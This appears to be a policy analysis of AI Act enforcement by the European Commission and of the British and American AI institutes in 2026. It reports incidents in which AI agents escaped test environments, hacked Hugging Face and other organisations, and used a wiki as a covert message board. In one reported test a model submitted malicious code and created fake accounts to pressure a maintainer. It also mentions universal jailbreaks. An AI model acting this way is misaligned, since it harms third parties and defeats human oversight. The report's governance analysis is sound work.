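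Under Article 93, the Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only if it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not mention Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties, so on its wording the Commission cannot order a provider to meet those duties without evaluating the model first. It can still fine the provider for breaching them. Oddly, Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission restricts, withdraws or recalls a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably want strong evidence before accepting that a recall was necessary.

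In emergencies, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission may do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It then needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the law.

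How well these measures would work depends on how the provider distributes its model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off for European users within hours. If people have already downloaded the weights, a recall will not remove the copies from their computers. For open-weight models, the measures are therefore mostly useful before release.

Many cases may end before the Commission requests anything. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further reason to act. For example, a company whose models had escaped from a test environment might promise to run dangerous tests only on machines with no internet connection. Christoph compares this procedure with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by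 changing their behaviour without a finding that they broke the rules.

Commitments can solve a problem much faster than years of litigation. But they leave open whether the original conduct was illegal, so other companies learn less from the case. Christoph also warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation. The procedural rules offer some protection against this. They allow the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, the commitments don't work, the company gave misleading information, or the risks from the model change significantly.

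### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum stays at €15 million and is therefore a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate.

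These are maximums. To set the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company has made.

The same ceiling applies to a company that breaks the Act's rules, ignores a requested measure, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to answer a request for information properly. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. This appears to be a mistake, since the official text as of 27 July 2026 contains no such tier. With a 1% tier, the company with €40 billion in turnover would risk at most €400 million for hiding its documents. If they revealed a breach that could bring a €1.2 billion fine, hiding them might look like the better option. Under the actual rule, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion in either case.

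The Commission may not be able to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Regulators often use these payments, which grow for every day or week that a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount, and the procedural regulation mentions them too. But the paragraph that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines, so a company could reasonably argue that the power doesn't cover periodic payments.

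Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and let it respond. The company has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. It may also ask to see the Commission's file, but its outside lawyers and experts can see more of the confidential material than its own staff can. The Court of Justice can later change or cancel the fine, as it can with fines over AI systems.

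The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A company therefore can't expect to avoid a fine just by answering slowly.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, shortly before these powers began, an AI agent got out of the environment in which OpenAI was testing it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, ran on two OpenAI models. OpenAI confirmed what had happened and, as Soares reports, called it an unprecedented security incident.

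Soares describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, but an earlier one came to light in September, when researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) includes it in a timeline of the Commission's first weeks with its new powers.

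Much of the criticism in Brussels concerned how the EU had learned of the break-in. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped steer the AI Act through the chamber, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response "silence".

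Benifei's complaint points to a weakness in the Act, which relies on companies to report their own incidents. If OpenAI had a duty to report this one, the AI Office should have heard about it directly and early. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce it. It is unclear whether the Commission could now fine a company for something that happened before August 2026.

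It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incident. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act does not apply to testing because it excludes research and development before release. On this reading, a model under test is not yet legally a general-purpose model, and its developer has no duties for it.

Article 55 provides a good argument for the other side. It tells providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use, which would be strange wording if nothing before release mattered. The lawyers could reply that the duties begin when a model goes on the market, and that the provider must then consider risks that arose during development. That reading is possible, but it would mean that a company could cause serious damage with an unreleased model without having any obligations to the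 AI Office.

The Commission takes a fairly broad view of what counts as the market. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can apply to a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company might argue that a safety test meets neither condition. Much would also depend on whether the two OpenAI models were already on sale in Europe, since the exclusion covers only use before a model reaches the market. No court has ruled on these questions. The Commission can avoid part of the problem by asking how a company secures the models it already sells.

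### The first weeks of enforcement

The European Commission had signalled before August that it would begin gently. In its published answer on the new powers, it called technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said that in one important way nothing would change in August. It would use formal powers if dialogue was not enough. An official told Soares that the AI Office wanted to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

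In an open letter, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She argued that the Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The Commission also faced opposing pressure from the United States. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

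The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, when it sent providers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach up to then as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers too modest. They showed that the Office expected a provider to have already worked out whether its model fell under the rules, drafted its documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

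Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said one strand covered safety and security and the other covered copyright and transparency. According to Cornelißen, the letters went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. This fits the Commission's stated preference, since it was already talking to the largest developers and so used its formal power first on companies it had not heard from.

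The Office had meanwhile opened its channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These companies have a particular advantage, because the Commission must hear them before it closes any formal proceedings that result from their complaints. Whistleblowers may be in a weaker position, because the Code refers only to the EU's existing whistleblower directive. Soder and Prović think this would probably not protect employees outside the EU, and many of the people who know most about the leading models work in California.

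### The warning of 11 September

New incidents made the gentle approach harder to sustain. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about this. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew weeks before the public confirmation. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned.

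At the Commission's daily press briefing on 11 September, Regnier went further, saying it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order and their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier set no deadline and did not threaten action against any particular model. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its power to withdraw a model depends on whether it is available there.

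In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case concerned the break-in at Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent its requests after finding these documents insufficient. This followed the approach the Commission had announced in the summer, which was to start with dialogue and use formal powers where dialogue fell short.

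Virkkunen confirmed the requests the same day at a summit in Dublin, without naming the companies. They dealt with security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On 9 October, Virkkunen had told the Scientific Panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That does not fit well with the September account, in which the letters went mostly to companies outside the informal talks. The Office most likely sent more than one round, but the Commission has not published a list.

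### Where things stood in December 2026

No evaluation under Article 92, measure under Article 93 or fine under Article 101 had been reported by early December 2026. Mätzler's article, dated 2 December, describes only requests for information.

The closest thing to an official test came from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which on 10 September had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Cornelißen does not describe the testing as an evaluation under the AI Act, and it does not appear to have involved the AI Office's power to compel access. The Office could also have begun its own evaluation without telling the public, since the procedural regulation does not require an announcement.

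The Commission has issued no fines after four months, but this is weak evidence of its intentions, because it must first read the answers to its requests, set out preliminary findings and wait at least three weeks for a reply. The lack of faster steps is stronger evidence. The Commission could have opened an evaluation of systemic risk without waiting for documents, and ordered interim measures if it saw an urgent danger and an apparent breach. As far as is publicly known, it chose to ask questions first, even after incidents that its spokesman treated as a sign that companies did not have their models under control.

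## Britain's AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since 2023, but unlike the European Commission, it has no power to demand access. For most of its existence, the largest developers have agreed to cooperate. In autumn 2026, a decision in Washington caused that arrangement to break down for some weeks, while MPs and ministers were already arguing about what the law should add.

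### Remit, staff and place in government

Most of the institute's work falls under research and deployment, especially testing new models before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). So the institute, though it lacks legal powers, probably has more people who can test a model than the European AI Office, whose two supervisory units are smaller and not entirely technical. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with drawing top technical people into government although it pays less than private companies.

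The institute can keep testing a model after it goes on sale but cannot order the developer to act on the results. In October 2026 the government also gave it the task of planning, with the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital ministry, how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for.

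The institute does little to promote AI. Other parts of government run the practical projects, such as two pilots in which the Government Cyber Unit used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. The institute helps industry mostly through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use Inspect too. The institute's international work also includes advising countries that are setting up similar bodies and taking a leading part in drafting technical standards.

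Its budget is harder to establish. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions another £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review, but gives no figure for the institute alone. The new money is for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

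The institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Until ministries were reorganised in 2026, it was part of DSIT, the science and technology department. On 30 November, the page on its website with de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed it under DSIT. Narayan, the minister who speaks for the institute in Parliament, holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is concerned with growth.

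The AI Security Institute can only advise, so its closeness to the prime minister matters a lot. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote directly to Burnham, who asked them to publish the letter on the day he gave evidence to senior MPs.

### From "safety" to "security"

The government used to define AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also have a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

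The change probably removed little work, since the institute's early published tests had largely left bias aside. It mainly removed the founding paper's promise to evaluate bias, so critics who wanted work on fairness had less basis for holding the institute to account.

The government treats accidents as part of "security", although a strict reading of the word would also exclude them because they have no attacker. Loss of control was one of the four areas for evaluation in 2023, and in October 2026 Narayan was still warning of agents that behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions.

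### What voluntary access has produced

The institute's access to models was uneven at first. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports on a 2024 inquiry by the Commons science committee, which found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The MPs considered this a breach of what the companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit. Public embarrassment was about the strongest sanction available, and the MPs asked the next government to identify the developers that had refused.

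Cooperation later improved. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on those tests. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2025, up from about one in ten in early 2024. The institute's testers also found a "universal jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. But these jailbreaks were getting harder to find. An expert needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

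The institute has also found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the government's accounts for 2025–26. This result depends most directly on voluntary access, which gives developers a chance to fix weaknesses before the public gets the model. The total does not show how serious the weaknesses were or how many the developers fixed, and no British law requires developers to fix them.

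These results also become less useful if access is interrupted. Tracking trends in cyber skills or safeguards means comparing successive generations of models, so a generation that the institute cannot test leaves a gap. Testing after release can fill part of the gap, but the developer then has to fix any flaws in a product that people already use.

The institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

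### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Problems first appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and not to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Claude Opus 5.5 as the second model within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to the institute.

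Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

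A senior American official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of testing American models before release, unless American agencies had previously finished their own tests early enough for the institute to run its own. In September they apparently did not finish early enough, at least for the models launched on the 22nd, so a request to wait kept the institute from testing those models before release.

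Anthropic appears to have complied, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Kelly reported that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either, but OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is unclear whether the company withheld them.

It is also unclear whether either company had a legal duty to comply, but Anthropic had a good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

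British ministers had no legal power to insist, so they negotiated. Narayan later described several weeks of work with the developers and the US government, from a gathering of AI companies hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the UN General Assembly in New York.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, calls this a softer stance on international safety work. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day Narayan told Parliament that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

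Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan's statement is therefore good evidence that pre-release testing was going on, but weaker evidence that those two companies had resumed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption must have lasted longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published.

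The dispute showed that voluntary access can require the consent of both the developer and its own government. Fear of British regulation may have encouraged companies to cooperate early on, but the US government can put far more pressure on an American developer than the British government can, and in September that pressure discouraged cooperation.

A legal right of access would have given Britain only limited help. The developer would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and might have released its model late in Britain or not at all. Still, it could have cited a legal duty in Washington, whereas a voluntary promise was easy to suspend. The Commission has never tested its own access power against an American objection, so it could face the same problem.

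### The July test and who supervises the tester

Voluntary access also lets the institute run dangerous tests. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. In an assessment published the same month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

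It is reasonable to test a model with its safeguards off, since a criminal may find a way around them. But this puts people at risk who have not agreed to take part, such as the maintainer of that project. Both published investigations were carried out by participants in the test: the institute, which chose the conditions, and Anthropic, which built the model. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute's work, but Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and so no AI regulator that sets rules for containing such tests, whoever runs them.

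Most proposals for new British powers concern what developers do. If Britain makes developers report escapes and near misses, it would be odd to exempt the state's own AI Security Institute, which handles the same models with fewer safeguards. The same question applies to the European Commission, whose testers may demand every level of access and have the provider turn off its logs.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

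Pressure for legislation grew quickly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether the developers' voluntary commitments are still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The same day, Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026).

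Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). On 14 September, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted an AI safety law and a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain. The new body would handle enforcement, and the institute would remain an adviser.

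In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the comparison also works against the government, because the factory inspectors could enter mills and punish their owners, while the institute has ample expertise but neither power.

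The government chose to add AI to a bill that was already before Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations must report serious attacks within 24 hours and face higher fines for failures. Narayan announced on 12 October that ministers were considering how the bill could also cover AI, including loss of control and the reporting of near misses.

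A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. An industry consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an act, are to follow.

Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models. Politicians could impose sanctions on companies that refused. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers and come within the bill.

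The two accounts are compatible, because a broad power can have a limited purpose. Its reach in practice will depend heavily on the secondary legislation. Smith describes the powers as the government's, so the institute would probably do the testing on behalf of ministers rather than become the regulator.

If Smith is right about how the clause works, it would bring developers under the rules based on their models' use in essential services, whereas the AI Act starts from a model's capabilities. That makes sense for a cybersecurity law, but it is a poor fit for the institute's main problem, which is getting access to models before release. Essential services such as energy companies are not yet customers for an unreleased model, so the clause may do little to secure that access unless ministers can apply it to a developer's next model because those services use its existing products.

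Smith objects that Parliament had too little time. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. The consultation addresses part of this complaint. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, so a broad clause gives ministers a good deal of discretion.

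Smith's second objection is economic. Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese models, which it also needs for finding weaknesses in its software. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, and the figures are consistent with that, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so other rules or ordinary commercial decisions must account for some of its 7%. The difference of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how heavier regulation might affect releases, though it could also have other causes.

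The bill had not become law by the end of November. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said that the government "will pass" it and would table one more amendment, committing the government to review whether the rules should also cover government services. That review is somewhat urgent because the work and pensions ministry had been attacked a few days earlier, and Burnham suspected that the attackers used AI.

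### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the most detailed case for legal powers. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, and the institute appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

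Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so the government can't easily dismiss the report as the work of the opposition. However, a committee can only make recommendations, which the government does not have to accept.

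The committee praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but finds that Britain cannot count on developers' goodwill. A developer may keep a new model from the institute until after the launch, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing when public testers and the company disagree about how safe a model is. The last of these gaps is the most awkward, because the institute could have full access, find a serious danger and tell the developer, and the developer could still release the model. Narayan's message to companies that cannot control a system's risks was "do not release the system", but present law does not require them to follow that advice.

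The committee identifies ten gaps in British law and policy. The EU has at least partly addressed most of them but has not closed them all.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU equivalent for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Providers set their own thresholds under the Code of Practice |
| Legal power to access models | The Commission can demand access for an evaluation |
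| Independent verification of safety claims | The Commission can appoint outside experts, and the Code sometimes requires an external evaluation |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use before release | Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies |
| Safety evidence before release | Signatories of the Code send a report at release or shortly afterwards |
| Mandatory incident reporting | A duty for providers of models with systemic risk |
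| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Few, since a recall cannot retrieve downloaded weights |
| Liability and redress | Mostly a matter for other laws |
| Protection for whistleblowers | An EU directive that probably does not cover staff outside the EU |

The EU's advantage over Britain is clearest on access, incident reporting and the power to stop a release. The difference is smaller before release, because the AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for approval. A British law that required safety evidence before release would go further than the AI Act.

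A right of access and a power to stop releases would also address different problems. The institute can test open-weight models, many of them Chinese, without the developer's help once the weights are published, but by then it is too late to stop the release. It needs the developer's help to test a closed model before launch, but the developer can still withdraw the model afterwards. A law that gave Britain only a right of access would therefore help more with closed American models than with open Chinese ones.

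The committee concedes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Britain could make access a condition of selling in the country, as the EU in effect does, but its market is smaller, so developers could more easily stay out of it.

The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks are acceptable, with research institutions informing those decisions. The institute could then remain a technical body. The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation on which the institute has relied, but this may be difficult once the institute's findings can lead a minister to block a product. Developers who now share problems freely might start communicating through lawyers. However, the committee's evidence that voluntary disclosure is incomplete suggests that developers are already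 less open than the government might hope, so there is less cooperation to lose.

### The case for international principles first

Burnham's government has not ruled out a dedicated AI law, but it wants international principles first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Under Burnham's proposed guardrails, people could detect when AI goes wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage risk, and AI would serve the public good. Britain hopes to get agreement on these guardrails during its G20 presidency in 2027.

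The argument rests mainly on where models come from and how they spread. Narayan told the audience in October that developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can be "an isolated island". A British ban would not remove such a model from foreign servers. Common principles could also spare developers from having to pass different tests in each country. The September dispute showed how little Britain can do alone when the US government objects.

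The same dispute also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments took three years to move from the Bletchley declaration to the present proposals, and during that time the institute's access depended on promises that a single request from Washington could suspend. International principles would probably also be voluntary at first, and someone would still have to enforce them in each country. Parliament could now pass a law requiring two of Burnham's four guardrails, incident reporting and independent checks, from any developer that sells in Britain.

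The committee recommends a single strategy that combines domestic legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It does not accept that Britain has to choose between domestic law and an international agreement. This looks more convincing than a strict sequence, since a domestic reporting law would hardly prevent an international agreement and might serve as a draft for one. The government has already departed from its own order by tabling the October amendment before it has the principles.

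### Whether to widen the remit into assurance

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access by expanding its work in other areas. Their main suggestion concerns AI assurance, an industry that other companies pay to check AI systems and vouch for them. In Britain the sector employs 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. With the right support, they write, it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, a figure they take from a 2025 government roadmap.

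The institute would develop Inspect into a standard tool, so that new assurance firms would not have to build their own and could hire people who already know how to use it. It would also help define what the government should require when it buys assurance, particularly for critical infrastructure, where Britain may want a domestic firm to do the checking. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing bodies in other fields, could then certify the firms that meet those requirements.

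None of this needs a developer's permission or an American official's approval. This would also extend checks to the many ordinary AI systems that a team of 100 could never examine itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's current remit as a security research body and would require a political decision.

They also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom they regard as its most important asset. They think the institute should not become a research funder or take the lead in bringing AI into public services. It already gives some research grants, so the limit on funding would be a matter of degree. They think doing fewer evaluations before release would free some staff for assurance.

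In late 2026 the government was moving in the other direction. It fought to keep pre-release testing, and has since asked the institute to help plan for incidents, publish details of proposed international standards, offer its expertise to other countries and support AI companies with independent evaluations. The same specialists would presumably do much of this work, because few others in government can. Maintaining Inspect and advising on purchasing standards would build on what the institute already does. Helping firms become trusted providers is a bigger step, because it would take experienced evaluators away from the newest models and give the institute a stake in the commercial success of the companies it was meant to help the government judge.

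## The American institute: from safety to standards and innovation

The request that interrupted British testing in September 2026 came from a White House office, not from the British institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a small unit of the standards agency NIST and has had three names since 2023. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Only days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a plan to keep "safety" in the name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,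 or CAISSI. Its tasks are almost exactly the same, and most of its record dates from its time as CAISI.

### The remits of 2023 and 2025

In 2023, the institute was meant to work on standards, test facilities and the authentication of AI-generated content. The six tasks in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) are less of a break with the past than Lutnick suggested when he presented the 2025 change. He complained in the statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

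CAISI still writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, which was central to the old institute's work. The guidelines are now meant for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and CAISI's list of tasks does not mention safety or the authentication of AI-generated content. But much of the earlier work would fit the new wording, including the draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models.

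CAISI's national security tests cover "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The British institute covers these subjects too, and has included loss of control from the start. Lutnick's department presumably chose the word "demonstrable" to keep CAISI away from more speculative dangers. But a model escaping its test environment has been a demonstrable risk on any reading since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

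The largest addition is work on foreign models, which makes up two of the six tasks. CAISI compares American systems with those of "adversaries", studies the adoption of foreign systems, and assesses the state of international competition. It also checks adversaries' models for security weaknesses, including backdoors (hidden ways for someone else to control a system), and for foreign influence on the models' users.

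Finally, CAISI has to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The 2023 goals included nothing like this. The EU's AI Act is the most obvious target because it binds American developers directly. CAISI and the European AI Office meet as fellow testers in the International Network, even though CAISI's job includes resisting rules that the Office enforces.

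### What rests on law and what on agreement

Congress created NIST by statute, but the commerce secretary established CAISI in its present form, acting under the president's direction. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would remain within the agency. A later secretary could probably rename, move or close CAISI without a new law.

CAISI's remit gives it no power to require developers to provide models, so it depends on voluntary agreements with them. It may also sign agreements with outside evaluators, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Such cooperation can include testing models before release, and NIST records that CAISI's predecessor ran one such test jointly with its British counterpart. The evaluations CAISI leads are unclassified, and it works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments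 and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and some of the tests, so the most sensitive testing presumably takes place elsewhere.

In a letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick why CAISI had reportedly removed documentation about its testing agreements. Without the documents, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has promised access to every new model or only to those it chooses, though a company might have good reasons to keep some terms confidential, such as how it protects its weights.

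The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the voluntary approach in 2025 but wanted Congress to give CAISI and NIST enough resources, CIO Dive reported. Proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had already raised doubts about NIST's capacity. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) still called CAISI "tiny".

### The assessment of Kimi K3

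CAISI's work on Chinese models serves both safety and industrial policy. In July 2026 it published a preliminary assessment, made with the British institute, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna quotes the main finding, that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations".

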